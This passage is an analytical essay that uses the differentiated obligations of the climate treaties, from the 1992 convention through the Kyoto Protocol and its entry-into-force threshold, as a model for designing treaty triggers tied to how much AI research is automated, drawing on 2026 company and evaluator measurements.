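# Differentiated climate treaty obligations as a model for AI research automation triggers

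## Unequal treaty duties and triggers for automated AI research

Many international treaties give their parties unequal duties, which lawyers call differentiation. Some states may have a different obligation from the rest, have to meet the same obligation later, or receive money and technical help to meet it. The climate treaties are probably the most disputed case. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 divided states into groups using fixed lists. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical emission limits only for the listed industrialised states. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every state writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renews it every five years.

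AI companies have begun to use their own models for part of the research that produces the next models. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the term "AI R&D automation" to any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. Some experts think this could lead to highly automated research, dramatically faster progress and systems that pose extreme risks. Others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

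Governments that disagree about whether the acceleration will come can still agree on a conditional rule, which sets out what they will do if it does. An AI research automation trigger is a rule of this kind. It puts a treaty duty into force once AI is doing an agreed level of AI research. The duty might be to report, to slow down or to admit inspectors. Negotiators would then have to decide whether one rule should bind every state or whether the level, the date or the duty should vary between states, a question climate diplomats have faced for more than thirty years.

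### The parts of a trigger

A trigger consists of a measure, a level and a duty. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has adopted a private version that shows all three. As Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it, the company measures how far AI speeds up its research, and it has set the level at two years of progress in one. The duty is a set of steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor what happens inside its own AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help.)

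The measure, the level and the duty can each go wrong separately. The measure may track something other than research progress. The level may be so high that the duty starts too late to matter, or so low that governments stop taking it seriously. A duty to publish a report does little if the danger requires a slowdown.

Someone must also decide when the level has been reached, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests how hard that can be. In an August risk report, the company stated that its models had not reached its early warning threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic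 declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A technical document from the day before the filing placed the company's newest released model below the threshold and described that assessment as uncertain.

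Zinner points out that both November documents can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The difference would be serious for a treaty because a duty triggered by a forecast may start months before one triggered by an observation. A state that wanted to delay its obligations would have a respectable technical argument for waiting.

### What companies and evaluators measure in 2026

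Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is the figure closest to a ready-made trigger. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as the level where AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It either collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and the company found no area in which it had reached AL5.

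A rise of that size in six months matters for treaty design. If governments had set the threshold at 10% and asked for annual reports, a state could have gone from far below the threshold to well above it between two reports.

The index has obvious limits as evidence because Anthropic designed it as a prototype, drew the data from its own Slack messages and other internal records, and rated its own work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed the development of future models. That description is fair but limited, because "leads" describes who does the work, not how much faster it gets done.

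OpenAI chose a milestone instead of a percentage. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by the company's own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is a model that works through a task by itself and a workday is eight hours. Before June, total agent running time had been below total human working time.

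OpenAI acknowledges that running time is a poor guide to results. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. OpenAI also warns that the figures easiest to gather, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret because their relation to research progress is uncertain, and that researchers will spend more and more of their effort on the tasks AI does worst. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the same problem at Anthropic, where human review of code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it, an instance of Amdahl's law.

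Under that law, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and the rest keeps its old pace, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI instead doubled the speed of 90% of the work, the factor would be about 1.8. These numbers are only illustrative, because the shares in Anthropic's index are not exactly shares of working time. But they suggest that most of the speed-up could come from work in which AI assists rather than leads. A trigger that counted only AI-led work would miss that contribution.

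METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, supports the same conclusion. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data and interviews, and measured the pace of progress itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark tests had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its staff heard that research at the company advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

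METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR added that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which was also very uncertain. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that they were around twelve times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

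Figures from one company, all within about three months of each other, put the share of work that AI leads at a quarter, the speedup in progress at a factor of two, and the gain that staff feel at a factor of twelve. Each measures AI research automation in some sense, but a treaty's duties would start at very different times depending on which one it adopted.

Outside assessment does not remove the problem of trust either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could accelerate other AI developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as keeping a road map from others who want to go faster.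 This difficulty would be sharper between rival states, because the evidence that best proves a state has crossed a trigger may also be the most useful to a competitor trying to catch up.

Another gap is that treaties bind states, while all these figures describe single companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and they publish in different units. Negotiators would have to decide whether a state reaches the level when its most automated company does or only when a national average does. They would also need figures comparable across countries.

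### One level, or several

Suppose governments could measure AI research automation and agreed on the level that triggers treaty duties. The simplest treaty would set the same level for every party, but the parties would reach it at different times. If each state's duty begins when its own research reaches that level, the duty falls first on the state whose AI research is most automated. A state some months behind remains unrestricted until it reaches the level too. Most observers would put the United States first and China second.

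A treaty could instead start every state's duty on the day the leader crosses the threshold. Both versions set the threshold at the same level but restrain different states on any given day, so "the same rule for all" doesn't settle when each state's duty begins.

Much of the argument for binding everyone at once is about competition. In a statement reprinted by Jack Clark of Anthropic, AI company staff said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026 when it called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow or pause together. In The Next Web's summary, a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads.

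Climate negotiators use the term leakage for a related problem, in which a restricted activity moves to states that don't restrict it. OpenAI has published what looks like a small example within one company. On 7 August 2026 it tightened security for Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class training experiments fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other kinds of model rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving their work to models outside the new restrictions. The data cover only one week at one company. Still, if computing power moves that fast between projects within a company, governments have reason to expect some movement between countries, at least where chips, money and staff can cross borders.

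The case for unequal duties starts from the fact that most states have no company near the trigger level. A duty to slow down would neither burden these states nor improve safety today. A duty to admit inspectors or produce detailed statistics would burden them for little gain in safety, and could deter them from joining the treaty. Some may also suspect that a uniform limit would lock in the leaders' advantage. Developing countries made a similar complaint about emissions limits, and the principle of differentiated obligations, which addressed it, has shaped climate law since.

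### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is the principle that all states share a duty to act but owe different amounts. Governments put it into Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, the non-binding statement of the 1992 Earth Summit, and into Article 3.1 of the climate convention, which is a treaty. The wording differs in a way that still matters. In Principle 7, governments based the differing responsibilities on states' unequal contributions to environmental damage. Developed countries also acknowledged a responsibility in view of the pressures their societies place on the environment and the technology and money they command. In Article 3.1, the parties added "respective capabilities" to the principle's name and agreed that developed countries should take the lead.

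The principle thus rests on two grounds, responsibility for past harm and present capability. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so a state that industrialised early has contributed to present warming even if it emits little now, and cutting its emissions today does not undo that contribution. Capability has nothing to do with fault. A rich state should do more because it can, just as a strong swimmer near an accident has more reason to go in than a weak one. Unlike a state's record of past emissions, which only grows, its capability can rise or fall with its economy.

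Governments have cared a great deal about the grounds on which they accept unequal duties. In Rio, the United States stated on the record that it accepted a leading role for developed countries because of their wealth, expertise and industrial development, but rejected any reading of Principle 7 that implied legal liability.

For many countries, duties based on responsibility for past emissions would be similar to duties based on capability. Britain had both a long history of coal and a high income, and Malawi had neither. For other countries the two grounds conflict. Russia and Ukraine came out of the Soviet Union with a heavy record of past emissions and collapsing economies. Singapore's income per head was above that of Portugal or Greece by 1992, but its share of the world's accumulated emissions was tiny. A treaty based on responsibility would therefore place much heavier duties on Russia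 and Ukraine than on Singapore, while one based on capability would do the opposite.

The first ground, responsibility, loses much of its force for AI research. Automated research has not caused a century of accumulated damage, and the harm that a trigger is meant to prevent lies mostly in the future. Responsibility would have to mean roughly contribution to a present risk, and it would fall on the states that host the most automated companies. Those states are also likely to be the most capable, so the same states would rank highest on both grounds more often than they do for climate. The two grounds would still diverge for other states. A wealthy state with no leading AI developer, for example, could afford to pay for inspectors although it adds little to the risk. The leading state could also fairly object that it has so far done nothing for which it owes compensation, which the early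 industrialisers could never really claim.

### How the convention sorted states

The convention's drafters sorted countries mainly by their existing membership in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), rather than by calculating each country's responsibility or capability. Annex I, the list of states with special duties to limit emissions, included the OECD's 24 members at the time, mostly rich market economies, and the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe, which the convention calls economies in transition. Annex II, the list of states that must also provide finance and technology, included only the OECD members. All other countries became non-Annex I parties by default.

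The second list meant that states like Russia, which had high past emissions and little money, had to act on their own emissions but did not have to pay for other states to act on theirs. No list dealt with the case of Singapore.

The drafters set no numerical test for either annex, whether of income, emissions per head or accumulated emissions. This helped in 1992 because every government could see before it signed which duties it would carry, and nobody had to defend a formula or a data set. But it also meant that a state's place on the lists did not depend on anything that could later change. A country whose income tripled would keep its place unless the other parties agreed to change it.

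The 1992 climate convention also differentiated between countries in ways other than its annexes. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023) identifies several of these further layers and uses them to argue that the shift to the Paris Agreement was more gradual than most accounts allow. The least developed countries form their own group, on a list that the United Nations maintains and regularly reviews. Article 4.8 names nine further categories with specific needs, including small islands, countries with low-lying coasts, countries prone to drought, landlocked countries and those whose economies depend on fossil fuels. The drafters defined none of these nine. A state declares that it belongs, and the other parties accept the claim, often tacitly. Qualifying phrases such as "if feasible" and "as appropriate" are a still softer form of differentiation, which leaves each government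 room to argue for its own circumstances.

Climate law has from the beginning sorted states by a closed list, by a list that an outside body keeps up to date, and by self-declaration. How loosely a treaty can sort states depends on what is at stake. A state that declares it has arid areas gets some consideration in aid decisions, so an exaggerated claim does limited damage. If a state could escape a limit on AI research by declaring that its laboratories were below the agreed level, a false claim would defeat the treaty.

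### Different duties, later dates, and help

The convention contains an example of each of the three kinds of differentiation. Annex I illustrates the **different duty**. Its members agreed to adopt policies limiting their greenhouse gas emissions, aiming to return them to 1990 levels, while the other parties accepted only general obligations such as drawing up inventories and programmes. Article 4.6 gave Annex I members with economies in transition some flexibility, including in their choice of baseline year.

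Reporting duties are an example of the **later date**. All parties must give the others a first national report on their emissions and policies. Under Article 12.5, Annex I parties had to deliver it within six months of the convention's entry into force for them. Other parties had three years, which could also run from the time when funding became available. The least developed countries could report at their discretion, so they had in effect no deadline, which is close to an exemption.

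**Financial and technical help** is the responsibility of the countries listed in Annex II. Article 4.5 requires them to take "all practicable steps" to promote, facilitate and finance the transfer of environmentally sound technology, "as appropriate". These qualifiers make the duty hard to enforce. Developing countries nevertheless secured Article 4.7, which ties how far they carry out their own commitments to how far developed countries deliver the promised money and technology. Developing countries therefore participate partly in exchange for this help, and a donor that fails to pay gives them a reason to do less.

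All three would be available to the designers of an AI treaty. The leader could admit inspectors while other parties only file reports. A follower could take on the leader's duty after a fixed delay, but a rival laboratory six months behind could use a six-month delay to catch up. Climate diplomats could give a small emitter ten extra years with little effect on the atmosphere. Help would need the most adaptation. A state that shares a cleaner power station loses some commercial advantage but benefits from reduced warming, whereas sharing the methods of its AI laboratories, even for safety, may speed up the research that the trigger was supposed to hold back. Anthropic gave this reason for withholding METR's evidence. Paying for monitoring equipment or training inspectors would carry less of that risk.

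## The Kyoto Protocol: binding targets for listed states only

Governments met in Berlin in March and April 1995 for the first conference of the parties to the climate convention. They concluded that Annex I states' aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 was inadequate, and they opened negotiations on a stronger agreement. They also decided in advance which states the new limits would cover.

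*Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000) is an eyewitness account, written for the convention's secretariat, that follows the talks article by article. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the negotiations, reviewed it, so it may present his choices favorably. Under the Berlin Mandate, Annex I states would develop policies and accept numerical limits on their emissions. The process would "not introduce any new commitments" for other parties, but it would reaffirm the general duties that all parties already had.

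Developing countries had refused binding limits on both of the grounds behind CBDR. They cited the industrialised states' historical responsibility, the priority of development and ending poverty, and their own lack of money to pay for cuts, according to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*. The division soon became known as the Berlin "firewall", a name that *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* traces to this conference.

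The mandate probably helped the talks start, because well over a hundred governments could take part without risking limits on their own emissions. But it also put any proposal for such limits, even for a later decade, outside the agreed agenda.

### The 1997 targets

Governments adopted the protocol in Kyoto on 11 December 1997. In Article 3.1, the states listed in Annex I of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) committed to keep their emissions within set limits, "individually or jointly", with the aim of reducing their overall emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. *Global Climate Change Governance*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), puts the average cut at 5.2%.

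Annex B sets each state's limit as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. UNFCCC's *Decisions Adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (1997) lists 92 percent for Britain, Italy, Switzerland and much of the rest of Europe, 93 for the United States, and 94 for Japan, Poland and Hungary. Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand had to stay at or below 100 percent, while Norway could rise to 101, Australia to 108 and Iceland to 110.

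Each state's limit was a five-year budget, so one cold winter did not put a state in breach. A government calculated its budget by multiplying its base-year emissions by its percentage and then by five. The protocol covers six gases or groups of gases, but for carbon dioxide alone, Japan's 1990 emissions of 1.17 billion tonnes would have given it a budget of 1.17 × 0.94 × 5, or about 5.5 billion tonnes. A state that expected to exceed its budget could buy unused allowance from another Annex I state.

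Each state's percentage reflected what its delegation could obtain by bargaining. Four days before the conference ended, UNFCCC's *Non-paper by the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1997) still offered ministers a choice between one uniform figure for all of Annex I and separate figures set by a process in an additional annex. Negotiators chose separate figures and then deleted the annex that contained the criteria. The resulting targets were highly differentiated within Annex I, but no rule in the treaty explains why Norway received 101 percent and Iceland 110 percent. Because each percentage applied to a state's own past emissions, the heaviest emitters of 1990 started with the largest budgets.

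### The voluntary article that negotiators deleted

Estrada wanted developing countries to be able to volunteer for emissions limits. His draft Article 10 would have let any state outside Annex I do so at any time. The state would submit an inventory of its emissions and a projection of future ones, choose its own base year and propose a limit. If the other parties accepted the offer, the limit would go into Annex B. Under a linked draft provision, the state could also have traded emissions, so a government that expected to emit less than its limit allowed could have gained by volunteering.

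This article would not have obliged any state to act, but the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, asked for its deletion. Depledge's account suggests why. The European Union said the article could serve new OECD members such as Mexico and South Korea, and both countries objected to candidates being singled out. The idea had come partly from the Alliance of Small Island States, whose chairman, Ambassador Slade of Samoa, complained that others had used it in ways the alliance never intended.

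The United States proposed that the parties adopt, by 2005, binding provisions that would give every state a numerical obligation and automatically apply progressively stronger obligations "based upon agreed criteria". It called this "evolution". The proposal is the closest parallel in the Kyoto record to an AI research automation trigger. Estrada kept it out of his negotiating text and judged that it lay outside the Berlin Mandate. On 5 December, New Zealand proposed a review, to end in 2002, that would set binding commitments for all but the least developed countries for the period after 2014. Forty-six delegations spoke, and most of those from outside Annex I were strongly opposed. The conference did not formally return to the subject.

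The article on voluntary commitments reached the final session almost unchanged. Fourteen speakers were broadly against it and thirteen broadly in favour, including Slade, who spoke for 36 countries. Estrada declared that there was no consensus and deleted the article. Argentina tried to revive the subject that same morning, but China and Saudi Arabia objected.

The opponents who sought the deletion reasonably feared that, once the treaty contained a voluntary category, rich states could press particular countries to enter it and treat a refusal as bad faith. The deletion still harmed the treaty, because it left a developing country that wanted a limit with only an older clause of the convention. Estrada considered that clause unworkable for most developing countries because it would have tied them to 1990 levels by 2000.

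### The Senate's conditions

During these talks, on 25 July 1997, the US Senate passed a resolution setting out the terms it would accept. The sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, and the vote was 95–0 (Biniaz, *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel*). The resolution had no legal force, but a US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, so the vote was a credible warning that the Senate could reject a treaty that did not meet its terms.

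The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed the United States signing any agreement that set new limits for Annex I states unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". The resolution also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

Senators defended the demand that developing countries make commitments partly on environmental grounds. They named China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea, and expected developing countries' emissions to pass those of the United States and the other OECD members as early as 2015. They called an exemption for such states "environmentally flawed". They added that unequal treatment, together with the size of the cuts, could lead to American job losses, raise energy prices and put exporters at a disadvantage.

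The resolution's wording left more room for differentiation than its reputation suggests. The Senate asked developing countries to "limit or reduce" emissions, and a ceiling well above China's 1997 level would have been a limit. But the Senate rejected a later date for these limits, and senators objected to the State Department's proposal to open talks on them only after Kyoto. The Berlin Mandate ruled out any new commitment for developing countries in this round, so no text could have satisfied both the mandate and the resolution. The administration went to Kyoto anyway.

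It is much less clear whether a Chinese commitment would have won the Senate over, because the condition about economic harm was separate. According to an article in the Congressional Record (1997) for the day of the vote, the Clinton administration's decision not to publish a formal estimate of the treaty's economic effects was a sign that the treaty would fail this condition. Byrd had raised both objections in a June statement to a Senate subcommittee, also in the Congressional Record, saying that the protocol could damage American industry and still fail to deal with the threat to the environment. The 95 senators who voted for the resolution presumably included some who wanted a better treaty and others who wanted none.

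Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 his successor, George W. Bush, rejected it. According to IISD, Bush argued that developing countries such as China would gain an unfair economic advantage because they did not have to cut their emissions. Some supporters of US action also complained about China. In a 2001 speech in the Congressional Record, one senator urged Americans to get their own house in order and accused the Chinese government of blocking all progress on developing-country participation.

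### Fifty-five parties and 55% of emissions

The protocol could enter into force without the United States, but only narrowly. Article 25 required ratification by at least 55 parties to the convention, including enough Annex I states to account for at least 55% of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

The 55-party requirement was the easier one to meet. Iceland was the 55th party to ratify, on 23 May 2002, according to the dates in the United Nations Treaty Series (United Nations, 1997). Of those first 55 parties, only Iceland, Romania and the Czech Republic had an emission limit. The treaty required nothing new of the others. If the drafters had required only a number of ratifications, as the small island states, Switzerland and the EU at first proposed, Kyoto would have become law while covering almost none of the emissions it was meant to control.

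Negotiators argued at length over what share of the listed states' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratifying states had to account for before the protocol could take effect. Japan and Canada asked for 75%. Estrada, who chaired the negotiations, insisted on a footnote warning ministers that this would give one party a veto. The footnote did not name the United States, which had 36.1% of the total. He lowered the figure to 60% and then to 55%, which was also closer to what the Group of 77 and China wanted. In the closing session Canada still asked for 65%. At that level the protocol could not have taken effect without the United States, because the other listed states together had only 63.9%.

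The official table of 1990 emissions makes it possible to test who could block the treaty at 55%.

| Annex I parties that stay out | Share held by the rest | Enough to enter into force? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% | Yes, barely |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |
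| United States and EU (15 members) | 39.7% | No |
| EU (15 members) and Russia | 58.4% | Yes |

Depledge writes that any two of the three biggest emitters, the United States, the EU and Russia, could prevent entry into force. On these figures, that is true only if one of the two is the United States. No state had a veto at the outset, but once the United States had left, Russia's 17.4% was enough to block the treaty. The treaty also needed Japan as long as Australia stayed out, and *Kyoto Protocol*, an encyclopedia entry, records that Australia did not ratify until December 2007.

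Japan ratified in June 2002, a few days after the EU, and Canada followed in December. That brought the total to about 44%, where it stayed for nearly two years. Russia risked little by joining, because its limit was its 1990 level and its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy. It could sell the difference. But it also had reason to wait, since the American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer and the treaty's other supporters now needed Russia to ratify. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that this would help the protocol's prospects. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, bringing the total to almost 62%. The protocol entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005, nearly ten years after the Berlin conference.

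An entry-into-force rule of this kind depends on figures that nobody can dispute. Estrada therefore used only the figures that Annex I governments had reported by the day of adoption, which excluded Ukraine, a large emitter that had not yet reported. Data from developing countries were too limited to use. Negotiators on AI research automation still lack comparable national figures, and they would also be dealing with very few important states. If two of those states host most of the relevant research, any high percentage threshold would give each of them a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

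### A second period without Canada, Japan and Russia

The first limits expired in 2012. In 2005, governments had begun negotiating a second period, but Canada, Japan and Russia declared that they would not take part. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* attributes the reluctance mainly to the continued absence of the United States and the growing share of emissions from Brazil, China and India. States that had accepted Kyoto in its original form were now making the objection that the US Senate had raised in 1997.

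Japan and Russia remained parties to the protocol but did not take on a new limit. Canada, whose emissions were far above its budget, gave notice of withdrawal from the protocol in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the first period closed, so Canada never faced consequences under the protocol for missing its target. Kyoto's limits were legally binding, but any party could leave on one year's notice.

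In 2012 the remaining parties agreed on the Doha Amendment, which set emissions limits for 2013 to 2020. New Zealand was among the states that chose not to take one. The United States and the other states that took no new limits had accounted for about 66% of the 1990 emissions in the official table, so the limits applied to states with roughly a third. The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's parties, most of which had no limits. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

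### What the targets did to emissions

A comparison of emissions before and after Kyoto is weak evidence of the protocol's effect. A table published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares changes in carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 to 2008 with the Kyoto limits.

| State | Kyoto limit, change from base year | Change in CO2, 1990–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | −6% | +8.2% |
| Australia | +8% | +52.9% |
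| New Zealand | 0% | +51.5% |
| Poland | −6% | −13.1% |
| Russia | 0% | −26.8% |
| Ukraine | 0% | −55.0% |

These figures show where the large falls occurred, but they do not measure compliance, because the limits also covered other gases, allowed for forests and trading, and applied to a five-year average. Emissions from the economies in transition as a group fell by 31.9%, mostly because heavy industry shut down in the 1990s, before any government had a Kyoto budget. To find the treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what each state would have emitted without it.

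Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, used data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007 to test whether emissions changed differently in states that took on limits than in states that did not. The comparison could mislead if governments ratified because they already expected their emissions to fall. The economists therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which states would ratify. Governments that like multilateral treaties tend to join both, and joining a court should not itself affect coal use. They found that a Kyoto commitment reduced a state's domestic emissions by about 7%. Its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions behind everything its residents consume, including imports, did not fall. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points.

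In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), the same two economists used data on the carbon embodied in goods traded between each pair of countries, by sector, to compare the same trading relationships before and after one side accepted a limit. Committed states' imports from uncommitted ones carried about 8% more carbon than they otherwise would have, and those imports became about 3% more carbon-intensive.

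The 8% is the rise in carbon imported from uncommitted states, not the share of the cuts that leaked. Suppose a state emits 100 units at home, and producing its imports from uncommitted states emits another 20. A 7% domestic cut saves 7 units, and an 8% rise in imported carbon adds 1.6, so just under a quarter of the saving is lost. An 8% rise would cancel the whole saving only if producing those imports emitted almost as much carbon as the state emits at home. The trade study is therefore good evidence of some leakage, but it does not by itself support the stronger conclusion from 2012 that footprints did not fall at all.

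Some of what looks like a response to Kyoto could be a response to cheap Chinese goods, because China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, only months before most of the listed states ratified, and its exports then grew very fast. The detail by country and sector in the 2015 study makes this less of a worry there. The data also stop in 2007, before the first budgets began.

Two later studies used synthetic controls and disagreed about whether Kyoto had reduced emissions. This method compares a state that has a limit with a weighted average of states that don't, with weights chosen so that the average matches the state's emissions before the treaty. If the state then emits less than this weighted average, the difference is the estimated effect. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, applied the method to individual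 countries and found very little evidence that Kyoto had reduced the emissions of the major emitters with binding targets. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, used a generalised version that gives an average effect across the ratifying countries, and estimated that their emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been without the protocol.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because one study judges individual countries and the other judges a group. If chance alone typically moved the estimate for a single country by 10%, a real cut of 7% would not stand out in any one country. In an average over 25 countries with unrelated errors, chance would typically move the estimate by only 2% (10 divided by the square root of 25), so a 7% cut would be easy to see. Both studies could therefore be right about their own question. An average can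 also reflect what happened in smaller states, while Almer and Winkler's conclusion is about the large emitters.

Leakage complicates both results. If a steel plant closes in Germany and its orders go to a country in the comparison group, emissions there rise because of Kyoto. This raises the twin's emissions and makes the treaty appear more effective than it was. A domestic cut of around 7% is plausible as an average, since two quite different study designs produce that estimate, but the reduction in world emissions must have been smaller.

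### The defence that listed states went first

Kyoto's defenders reply that the treaty did what its drafters intended, because the listed states took the lead, as called for in the convention, and met their obligations.

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examined the final accounts of the 36 states that took part throughout and found that all of them complied. Only nine emitted more than their budgets, and they covered the excess with units from the protocol's trading and project mechanisms. Together the 36 beat their combined target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but the paper attributes about 2.2 billion tonnes of this to "hot air", surplus allowance that existed because some former communist states had limits far above their likely emissions. The 36 also excluded the states most likely to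 fail, since the United States never joined and Canada withdrew. Their full compliance is therefore weak evidence that binding limits can constrain a reluctant state.

Even a fully successful first step would have reduced global emissions only slightly. According to IISD, developed countries produced about half of the world's annual emissions in the early 2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* puts the American share at 18% in 2005, which leaves roughly 32% for the developed states inside Kyoto. A 7% cut in that share would have lowered the world total by a little over 2%, before any leakage. Meanwhile, emissions were growing twice as fast in developing countries as in developed ones.

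A small first step can still be worthwhile if others follow, but the defence of Kyoto is weakest on this point. The protocol provided for later rounds of targets for Annex I states but set no date, test or procedure for bringing in the rest. Proposals from the United States and New Zealand that would have supplied one failed in 1997, along with the draft article on voluntary commitments. China and India offered voluntary pledges in 2009. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* links those pledges to pressure created by the two countries' own growing emissions, which explains them at least as well as the example of the listed states does.

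Kyoto's defenders have a good argument that China should not have had to accept the same limit as the United States in 1997, because an equal cap would have locked in a very unequal distribution of emissions per person. In 2005 China emitted 19% of the world total, slightly more than the United States, but had more than four times as many people. This justifies a lighter duty for China, but not a treaty with no agreed point at which that duty would become heavier. The US Senate had asked developing countries for dates and numbers, but not for equal numbers. A treaty with a slower schedule for China would have come closer than Kyoto did to meeting both the Senate's request and the concern about fairness.

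Parties to an agreement on AI research would have much less time to correct such an omission, because a follower only months behind could overtake a restrained leader before another round of talks produced a text.

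## Disputes over who counts as a developed country

The 1992 climate convention gives heavier duties to "developed country Parties" but does not define a developed country. In practice, governments treat almost every state outside Annex I as a developing one. Some states have explicitly claimed that status. South Africa had an industrial economy that ran mostly on coal, but its Department of Environmental Affairs and Tourism announced in *Ratification of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) that the country had ratified "as a developing country".

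The Kyoto Protocol made being outside Annex I more valuable, because it set no limit on those states' emissions. A few states have since tried to change groups, but many more have stayed in the same group while their incomes and emissions rose.

### The rules for changing group

Under Article 4.2(f) of the convention, the parties had to review both annexes by the end of 1998, but they could change a state's listing only with that state's approval. An annex amendment adopted by the conference binds every party six months after the UN notifies them of it, except those that object in writing.

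Under Article 4.2(g), a state outside Annex I can also notify the UN at any time that it accepts the Annex I duties to limit and report emissions. No other government has to agree. However, the state doesn't join the Annex I list, and the clause gives it no numerical target of its own.

The rules for amending Annex B, Kyoto's list of targets, are much stricter. The state concerned must consent in writing, the conference must adopt the amendment, and three-quarters of the protocol's parties must then deposit formal acceptances, so a government that does nothing in effect votes no. Three-quarters of about 190 parties is more than 140 governments, and many of them need approval from a cabinet or parliament first.

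The consent rule was a sensible way to get signatures in 1992, since few governments would have joined a treaty that let others raise their obligations by vote. But it meant that the 1998 review could not move a state that had become rich and preferred to stay in the lighter-duty group. Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2012), in *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations*, point out that the convention had no built-in rule that used income or emissions to decide when a state should move to the heavier-duty group, a step called graduation.

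### States that tried to move

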